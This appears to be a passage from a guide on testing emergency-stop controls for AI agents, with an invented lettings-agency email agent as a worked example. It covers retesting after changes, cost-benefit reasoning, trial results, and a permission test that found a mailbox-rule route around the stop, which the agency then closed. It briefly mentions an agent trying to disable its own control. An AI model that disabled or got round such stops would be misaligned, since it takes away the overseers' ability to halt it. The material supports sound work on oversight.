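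Changes to an AI agent's model, tools or permissions can each invalidate a different part of the test result. A new model may work twice as fast, or do with one command what used to take fifty, so the old harm count would no longer be accurate. A new tool gives the agent another way to act, which the stop may not cover. A new permission may let the agent reach the stop program itself.

It makes sense to repeat only the tests that a change could affect and to run the full set once a year. If every change required a month of trials, companies would put off updates, including security fixes. To make sure the deployer hears about changes, its contract should require the developer to announce a new model before switching customers to it. The deployer should also insist on being able to suspend the system without the developer's consent, as ESMA expects of trading firms that use algorithms from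 outside suppliers.

### Which tests to combine

An agent that can do serious or irreversible harm should have to pass both a user trial that counts the harm and a permission test. Passing the user trial shows that people can stop the agent soon enough, and passing the permission test shows that the agent can't take that ability away. A good result on one can't make up for a failure on the other.

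The remaining tests have supporting roles. Users can learn from the documents where the control is, and later reviewers can see what the maker promised. A demonstration lets the deployer check that the button is connected before 93 people spend time testing it. A model test can show whether an agent cooperates well during a controlled stop, but passing it should never excuse a weak external stop. If a model fails by trying to disable the control, the deployer should hold back the release even if the attempt didn't succeed, because the next attempt may exploit a gap that the tester missed.

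There is a good case for lighter tests where the harm is small or reversible. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in twenty years, and a user trial and the repairs it prompts raise the chance of stopping the agent in time from 80% to 95%. If a fault costs *H*, the trial and repairs are worth 0.05 × 0.15 × *H*, or 0.0075*H*, a year. For a shop whose agent could do at most £2,000 of damage, that is at most £15 a year. Making the shop spend thousands of pounds on a trial would protect almost nobody and might persuade it to keep an older, less safe product.

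By the same calculation, the trial is worth £150,000 a year if 10,000 shops use the agent. The developer of a mass-market product should therefore run the user trial, even though each customer has little at stake. A shop that uses the product unchanged can rely on the developer's result and try the button once on its own devices.

The claim that an agent's actions are reversible also needs testing. For an agent that sorts photographs into albums, a documentation check and a demonstration are enough, provided someone has let it scramble a few hundred pictures and then restored them. ESMA similarly accepts that firms doing simple algorithmic trading may need less extensive testing than those doing highly complex trading.

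### Assessing an email agent

In this invented example, a lettings agency with 240 employees uses an AI agent to answer tenants' emails and tidy the shared inbox.

The specification lists two harms: replies sent to the wrong tenant and emails deleted by mistake. Deleted emails stay for 30 days in a bin that the agent has no permission to empty. Replies are harder to take back, so the program that sends them allows only one every six seconds, and an employee must approve any that contain an attachment or bank details. Any employee may halt the agent from an office computer or a phone. After a halt, an employee must approve every reply before it is sent.

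The agency decides that it could apologise to 20 tenants after a fault, but not to many more. The agent sends one reply every six seconds, so the agency has 120 seconds to stop it. A separate program compares the name in each reply with the tenant's record and sends an alert after the third mismatch. The agency expects an employee to need 45 seconds to notice the alert, 20 to decide, 20 to reach the control and 5 to operate it. It expects the agent to take another 10 seconds to halt, for a total of 100 seconds.

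Before testing begins, the agency sets the pass mark at no more than one failure in 93 trials. A trial fails if the agent runs for more than 120 seconds, sends more than 20 wrong replies, or is still running when the app reports that the agent has stopped. Testers build a copy of the inbox with dummy addresses. They choose 93 employees and test 62 on office computers and 31 on phones, some at night. In ten of the phone trials, the connection drops just as the employee presses the button. This is more often than in real use, so the overall result should be conservative.

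| Condition | First round: successes | Retest: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Office computer | 61 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
| Phone, normal connection | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Phone, connection drops | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 87 of 93 | 92 of 93 |

The control failed the first round, with six unsuccessful trials. One employee took 131 seconds because he rang his manager before pressing the button. The other five pressed it in time, but the stop command never left their phones. The app displayed "Stopped" as soon as they touched the button, so they put their phones away. When the testers ended those trials after ten minutes, the agent had sent about 100 wrong replies in each.

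The agency changes the app to display "Stopping" until the stop program confirms the halt. If no confirmation arrives within three seconds, the phone also sends the command as a text message, which can often get through when the data connection has failed, and displays an instruction to use another device. A forged message would cause only a needless halt. The agency tells all its staff that they don't need a manager's permission to stop the system.

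The repair changed the app for everyone, so the testers run another 93 trials instead of retrying only the five cases that failed. The new trials use employees who didn't take part in the first round. This time one trial fails, involving an employee whose phone was on silent at 2 a.m., and the control passes.

The test result is weaker for phones than for the control as a whole, because 30 successes in 31 trials support only a success rate above 85%. At night, everyone depends on a phone. Instead of paying for more trials, the agency holds replies written between 8 p.m. and 7 a.m. until an employee releases them in the morning. If a fault occurs at 2 a.m., the affected replies stay in a queue and don't reach tenants.

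A tester signs in with the agent's credentials. She cannot end the stop program, edit the staff list, empty the bin or release held replies, but she can create a mailbox rule that answers every incoming email automatically. The mail service would keep applying that rule after the agent had halted, so the agency removes the agent's permission to create mailbox rules, and her second attempt fails. The halt takes 9 seconds at twice the traffic of the busiest hour, within the 10 allowed.

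In the model test's 200 simulated runs, the model stops work every time the program sends the instruction to wind down, but its list of unfinished conversations is wrong in 12 runs. Staff will therefore take that list from the activity log.

The whole assessment costs just under £8,000. Most of that covers 20 days of the testers' work at £350 a day, and the rest covers 15 minutes of time for each of the 186 participants.

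Three months later, the agency wants the agent to send text messages to tenants as well. It doesn't repeat the user trial, because the button, the alert and the phones haven't changed, but it does repeat the harm count. It finds that the new tool can send a message every second, which would reach the limit of 20 after 20 seconds, before most employees had noticed the alert. The agency puts texts and emails through the same six-second queue, and a tester confirms that one press stops both.
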